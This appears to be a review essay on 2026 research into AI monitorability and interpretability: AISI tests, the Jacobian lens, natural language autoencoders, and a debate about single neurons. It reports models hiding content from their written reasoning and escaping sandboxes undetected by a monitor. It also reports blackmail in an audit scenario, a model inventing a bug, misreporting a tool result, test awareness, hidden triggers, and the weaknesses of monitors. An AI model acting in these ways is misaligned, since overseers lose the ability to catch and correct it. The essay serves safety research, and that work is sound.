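The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

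One test used maths problems that models had to solve without writing out steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only six-minute problems. AISI also told models to keep certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words.

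In another test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

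OpenAI based its finding that Astra is harder to monitor on a similar decline. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In 2025, OpenAI reported that researchers feared changes in training, or even continued scaling, might make written reasoning less revealing. If scaling alone is enough, written reasoning will become less revealing even if no developer wants it to.

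### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is ready to use but hasn't written. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The logit lens works near the end of a model but produces mostly gibberish in earlier layers, because later layers change how the model represents information.

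The Jacobian lens takes those changes into account:

1. Choose a layer *L* and a token position *t*. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the stream at the final layer, at that token and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.
2. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 varied texts:
 *J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*L*, *t*), for every *t*′ at or after *t*
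3. To read a new activation *h* from that layer, calculate
 scores = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* · *h*))
 where *U* is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, norm rescales the stream as the model does, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.
4. List the words with the highest scores.

The average is meant to separate a concept from how one particular text uses it. The table gives invented effects of strengthening the same direction in three texts.

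| Text | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0 | 3 |
| A story set in an attic | 3 | 0 |
| A question about what bit a hiker | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The average shows that the direction means "spider". In the first text, the model happens to use that concept to work out the number 8, so that text alone would suggest that the direction means "8".

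Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

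Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which worked only in later layers. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has the answer, and that the result did not arise because the "ant" direction already contained a little of "6".

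The lens can also follow longer chains. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", 21 rose to the top of the list about 70% of the way through Opus 4.5, followed by 42 and then 49.

### A privileged workspace

Gurnee and colleagues then argued that these directions form something like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many specialised processes at once, and people can report and reason with only what is selected. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discussed drafts with Anthropic, which changed its report partly in response (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*).

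The proposed workspace consists of all combinations of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether this small part is special, the researchers represented each unspoken step differently, as a difference between average activations, and split that difference into parts inside and outside the workspace. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace.

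This is better evidence than similar results on what the model reports about itself. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so they were likely to influence reports, but its definition doesn't require them to carry silent reasoning.

Other experiments tested which tasks depend on the workspace. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while it read a question about the text. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Accuracy on school maths problems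 fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held what the workspace otherwise would.

A workspace should also make one concept available for many purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers produced the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, so the lens may be missing part of the workspace, or the model may handle concepts such as small numbers outside the workspace.

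The comparison with the brain is loose. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors or the loops that connect them, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. More important for safety, one of their experiments suggests that a harmful plan might not have to pass through the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and the swap that would have changed a count made no difference. The numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might carry out a deception in the same automatic way if it had practised it often enough.

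### Single words as evidence

The lens was still useful in audits. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "scandal" appeared as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" when it learned of its replacement. These words are weak evidence of intent, since they would also occur to anyone summarising the story. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13. Steering against test awareness in the same model gave similar results, and the same doubts apply here.

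In a more telling case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and turned to inventing one. "Panic" appeared at the point where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace idea to design a training method. They taught a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. After training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. This supports the claim that what a model is ready to say affects how it reasons silently. It also means that developers can change what the lens shows, so when a word like "honest" newly appears, auditors should check that the model's behaviour has improved too.

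In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced a refinement called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, though some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights:

*J* = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + …

In practice, the weights mainly discard bad clusters. Suppose 90% of positions link a direction to "spider" with a strength of 4, while the rest link it to an irrelevant word with a strength of 50. The plain average is 3.6 for "spider" and 5 for the irrelevant word, so the irrelevant word would rank first. Without the noisy cluster, only "spider" remains. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also changed how they calculate the Jacobians and filtered out spurious words, and the J++ lens revealed unspoken steps more reliably in their tests.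 The lens is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use.

Individual words in a readout remain ambiguous even with better averages. In a discussion of *A global workspace in language models*, a commenter noted that "absolutely" could mean agreement or be the start of "absolutely not".

### From activations to sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The training has two stages:

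1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that let the reconstructor come closest. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps improving its own predictions.

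If *h* is the activation, *z* the verbaliser's description and *R* the reconstructor, both copies are trying to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't reward true or even readable descriptions. When the researchers skipped the first stage in early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the score rose. A penalty for straying too far from the original writing style also helps keep the descriptions readable.

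Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require researchers to know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is the most convincing published case, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

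### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's answers and counted an answer as test-aware if the description of any one token indicated this awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, 26% on a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

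The contrast with real use matters more than the rates themselves, because with 50 descriptions per answer, a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of answers. The rates also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and never rose when they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic. On the blackmail scenario, though, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Few of the sampled tokens fell in the sentence that mentioned a test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't reflect it. The absence of descriptions that mention testing is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

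The researchers also returned to the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. An AI agent without access to the training data found the aim in 12–15% of investigations when it had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the model's odd habits. The conditions were hard and the improvement is real, but at least 85% of investigations with the natural language autoencoder still failed. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success, though the auditor would still have to recognise which report was right.

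The result also depended on reading the right layer. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the underlying aim. When the agent could search the original pretraining documents, it did well without any descriptions, and adding them did not help.

### An accurate rebuild from false sentences

Many claims in these descriptions are false. For Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme of a text were true 64% of the time, those about particular names 28%, and those about finer details 24%, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but has no such text to check when a description claims that the model is trying to mislead a grader.

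In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training objective can't solve this problem, because a description only has to identify an activation, and a false one can do that. Suppose a model reads texts about either dogs or baking, and the verbaliser writes "baking" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about baking. A reconstructor that has learned the swap will rebuild every activation perfectly, and the pair will score as well as a truthful one.

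An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, came surprisingly close to this. The experimenters asked Claude to make false guesses in the first stage, then trained the autoencoder as usual. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained autoencoder, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true. For the normally trained one, 7.6% of claims were rated true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

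This is partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal guess, the one about the last token, still scored 0.67. The test used a small model and little training data, and even its normal descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. It shows that a high score doesn't establish that the larger model's descriptions are accurate, though it doesn't show that they are equally bad.

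In a more reassuring test, the experimenters ended every first-stage guess with Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training can therefore remove fixed, irrelevant additions, but a falsehood that varies with the text may help identify the activation and so survive.

Researchers disagree about whether more training increases invented details in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations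 instead of matching a single one. It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details in three families of open models.

### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, reorder or translate the description | The score fell only slightly | Makes a secret code unlikely, but plain statements can still be false |
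| See whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens | Recurring claims were more often true | An error can recur too |
| Delete a claim and rebuild the activation | Deleting true claims did more harm on average | Too noisy to judge one claim |
| Edit the description, then steer with the difference between the two rebuilt activations | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a poem's description worked about half the time | Other sentences in the description may still be false |

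The last check is the most informative because it tests an effect on the model. In a stronger version, a prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

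Another objection is that a verbaliser might only be reconstructing the text the model has just read. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) deliberately recovers the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about the recovered text, which anyone can inspect. The method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the best alternative. But an auditor usually has the source text already and wants to know what the model added to it.

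Models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it provide a better test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the verbalisers had been trained on the original models. The verbaliser can't have copied the word from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. This should remove much of what the text alone contributes, and the method still recovered the word for most of the models.

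### Content without a mechanism

None of these checks establishes how a model reached its answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, but explicitly does not assess whether the claim describes what the model computes next. The Jacobian lens provides somewhat more evidence, since swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that the answer depends on the animal. It still doesn't identify the attention heads and neurons that produced "spider" or converted it to 8.

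Attribution graphs can supply some of those connections. When Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result, the descriptions first suggested that the model had used an answer worked out in advance, and the graph then confirmed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses quickly, then testing them with slower methods.

The verbaliser also makes errors harder to trace. A sparse autoencoder or a probe performs a simple calculation, so researchers can see which part of an activation produced a reading. The verbaliser is a full language model and may draw conclusions that the original model never reached. It may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

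Describing activations in sentences also takes a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read, and the blackmail test showed that a small sample can easily miss the one sentence that matters.

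## Autumn 2026: Single neurons reconsidered in very large models

Sparse autoencoders, lenses and natural language autoencoders all convert a model's activations into another form for researchers to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that researchers can mostly skip this step and study the neurons directly. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he says he and others misread the evidence for superposition that had led the field away from neurons.

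### The cars and the dogs again

*Zoom In* gave only one example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Recovering it would require a later neuron to combine the dog neurons in the right way. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing a car feature. He attributes their apparent car pattern to ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

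He also has a new explanation for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage of the essay, he thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both contain.

A retrained network provides better evidence than either example. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames design flaws that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers seem even harder to interpret. He retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, kept its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If the original had mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, a new version of the same size should have had much the same problem.

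Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The small networks did not combine cars with something unrelated to save space, although superposition predicts that they would. This is strong evidence about one family of image classifiers, but it doesn't refute the 2022 results from toy networks, which did store unrelated features together. Language models also have to represent a huge number of rare concepts, and their rarity makes superposition worthwhile.

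A narrower version of the claim may be easier to defend. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also notes that a recent parameter decomposition found fewer active parts than neurons in a model's MLPs.

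The residual stream needs much more compression than the neurons do. If five million neurons write to a stream a few thousand entries wide, they can't each have a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers could read the neurons directly but might still need probes, lenses or autoencoders for the stream that connects them.

### How a neuron acquires a second job

Many neurons still respond to more than one thing, which Cammarata explains by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by responding to one thing and expands to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original, messier design and followed the least legible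 neurons he could find. They seemed to expand in the same way.

The two explanations make different predictions. If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, the concepts a neuron represents should be no more closely related than those of different neurons. If a neuron's new concepts develop from its earlier ones, snapshots from training should show the links between them. But an inventive observer can find a link between almost any two concepts, so a fair test would give people pairs of concepts, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and ask them to tell which were which.

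The difference matters for audits because an auditor who knows a neuron's main function can guess where to look for related ones. If functions were packed into neurons arbitrarily, knowing the main one would not help locate the others.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor, related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand roughly 2–4%.

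A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, including this one, the activation is a product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

*x* is the MLP's input from the residual stream, and *g* and *u* are learned lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is −2, the activation is 2.86 × (−2), or about −5.7. A negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds to the stream, so studying positive and negative activations separately is reasonable.

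The contrast with earlier results is striking. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the models, the tools and the criteria have all changed since then:

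- The new figure counts poles. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, can now count as two poles with one job each.
- It depends on how far down the range of activations the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- Related offshoots don't disqualify a neuron.
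- Better tools look at the text that follows as well as the text that came before. One tool gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated jobs" because it had missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

Looking ahead corrects a mistake, while counting poles and discounting weak activations make the standard easier to meet. Nobody can tell from the two percentages how much of the improvement came from each change. Applying the new criteria to the 2023 model would help separate their effects.

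Cammarata himself treats the 90% as a rough guide and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without a number. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, he estimated that closer to 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters more than the score.

### Three tests on one model

A month later, Goodfire published the experiments that the essay lacked. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

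They first asked how many neurons the model needs at once. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen by 0.058, which makes the correct token about 6% less probable on average. That is a small rise for removing so many activations, but even a small rise can be equivalent to losing much of a model's training. In a discussion of autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) urged researchers to convert such changes into lost training compute. When he and his colleagues later decomposed a small language model, a rise of 4.8% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of its training. The conversion for a large Qwen model could be quite different, but 2.9% isn't obviously negligible.

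Tigges and colleagues then asked how many roles each neuron has. Each time a neuron was active, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and how later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a better criterion than whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because texts that seem unrelated may lead to the same computation. They still found some neurons that do have several meanings. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, which a short label could easily omit.

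Finally, they had AI research agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them in plain language. They tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description of the neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. This is an easy baseline, since most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A description that said only "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded just to Denver. A harder test would use passages about other western states, or passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron.

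Even 95% accuracy may not be enough for a monitor. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where it is active and 5% of those where it isn't, fewer than one in 50 of the flagged passages will be ones where the neuron is active.

**Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions repaired:

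score = damage repaired ÷ damage that could be repaired

The score was 73% where the neuron was highly active. This is a percentage of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean repairing 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The test is still much harder than detection, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates as well as whether it does. Gao, a critic of easy measures, favours a similar test for autoencoder features. A complete explanation would have to pass the test with all the neurons replaced together, when their errors could compound.

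Using the descriptions, the researchers could produce new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is hard to do with a merely plausible description. It shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the description may miss other things that also activate it.

The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and most of a neuron's influence on the model came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Ignoring weak activations is therefore reasonable when explaining typical behaviour.

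Interpretability methods can also find plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a 2009 experiment in which standard methods of analysing brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They warn that probes, autoencoders and even causal tests can give convincing results on networks with random weights, so researchers should test each finding against a specific alternative. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline, but giving the agents a network with shuffled weights would also show how often they write a good description of a meaningless neuron.

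### A smaller share of a larger number

The sparsity result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
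|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. Describing the 286,000 neurons needed for one token, at ten words each, would take nearly three million words. An investigator would read only the descriptions relevant to a particular question, but would first have to find the neurons that mattered to it.

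inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% covers only the experts that the router chooses. The model has another expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that expert, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%, so the model is still fairly sparse, just less so than the original figure suggests.

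The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, which limits what can activate its neurons. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. That may not be true of the model Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

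None of these tests were run on the largest models. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that the companion paper would cover them in more detail. But the abstract of *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* presents results only for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so for now the claim about Kimi K3 rests largely on his statement. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire therefore has the means to study neurons at that scale, although recording them is much easier than showing that people can understand them.

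### A hunch or a turning point?

The essay drew attention well beyond interpretability research. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Christopher Potts, however, said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also thought Cammarata used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

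Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very few of the computations neurons perform together. For example, researchers understood the trigonometric method for modular addition only when they saw how the network combined several frequencies. Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

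Potts's criticism was fair in October, when the evidence for language models was preliminary and informal. The November experiments answer part of it, and work from outside Goodfire supports them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from autoencoder features.

Jasmine Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic also studied single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention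 "John", which is what the two cases share. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Goodfire has money at stake, which is a good reason to want independent replications but isn't evidence that its results are wrong. A startup that sells ways of understanding AI models benefits if customers believe the models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* also reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the company had previously promoted a rival approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric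 Ho, discussed breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders.

### From labels to dangerous behaviour

Neuron descriptions have been of some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to a model's output, with no further training. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also done less well than such classifiers in 2025. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

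Single neurons were also useful for comparing a model with an earlier version. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had hidden triggers or had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, partly because the new training reused the neurons' existing functions, so their old descriptions remained informative. An auditor who has only the final model, or who is looking for an aim that developed during the original training, would lose much of this advantage.

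The most direct safety finding concerns unlearning, or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. On a test of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised best appeared to work somewhat like a hidden trigger. A developer who only asked the model questions might conclude the knowledge was gone.

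Predicting a new danger is harder. For example, the models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023 might have a neuron for 2024. The description "dates in 2024" would be accurate and sound harmless. Other neurons might represent common security flaws, information that any good programming model needs. The danger is in the connection between these neurons and the one for 2024, so an auditor could have a correct description of every neuron and still miss it.

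Errors also compound when researchers connect neurons into a circuit. If a circuit has 20 neurons, and the description of each neuron independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 54%. At 90% each, it is 12%. Researchers can correct some of these errors with experiments on the whole circuit, but they have to know which circuit to test.

Averages can also hide rare behaviours. Suppose a dangerous behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and deleting the weakest activations destroys it, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.00005, about a thousandth of the increase in the earlier example. The small overall effect of removing weak activations is therefore almost no evidence about whether a rare behaviour depends on them. The neurons that nobody understands could matter as well. If 2–4% of poles remain unexplained, a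 model with five million neurons has 200,000 to 400,000 unexplained poles.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, would like to see the tests repeated on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are the conditions under which attribution graphs had also been weakest. The post proposes a simple minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

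The models with the 2024 trigger would make a good first case. Someone who read only the prompt and didn't know about the training would expect the same code in both years. Neuron descriptions would meet the standard if an agent who also didn't know about the trigger used them to predict that the code would be vulnerable in 2024.

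## December 2026: How research teams now choose what to study

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction, which lets researchers examine a concept or an emotion without first finding the neurons behind it.

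Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, their written reasoning may reveal less in future, and Anthropic wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. These are reasons to do other work first, but they don't show that complete understanding is impossible. A team could accept all of them and still hope that another group pursues it.

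### What Anthropic's team works on now

One line of work is monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Suppose an agent is testing a company's network and writes that it will stay within the agreed limits, while its activations suggest a plan to go further. An overseer who reads only the text would see nothing wrong. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Lindsey's post, Anthropic says methods for reading activations aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but can already help catch problems that other monitoring might miss.

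It will be hard to find out how reliable these monitors are. Researchers have no independent record of what a model was "thinking", so they can't count a monitor's misses and false alarms directly. They can test it on plans they have planted, but natural plans may not look the same.

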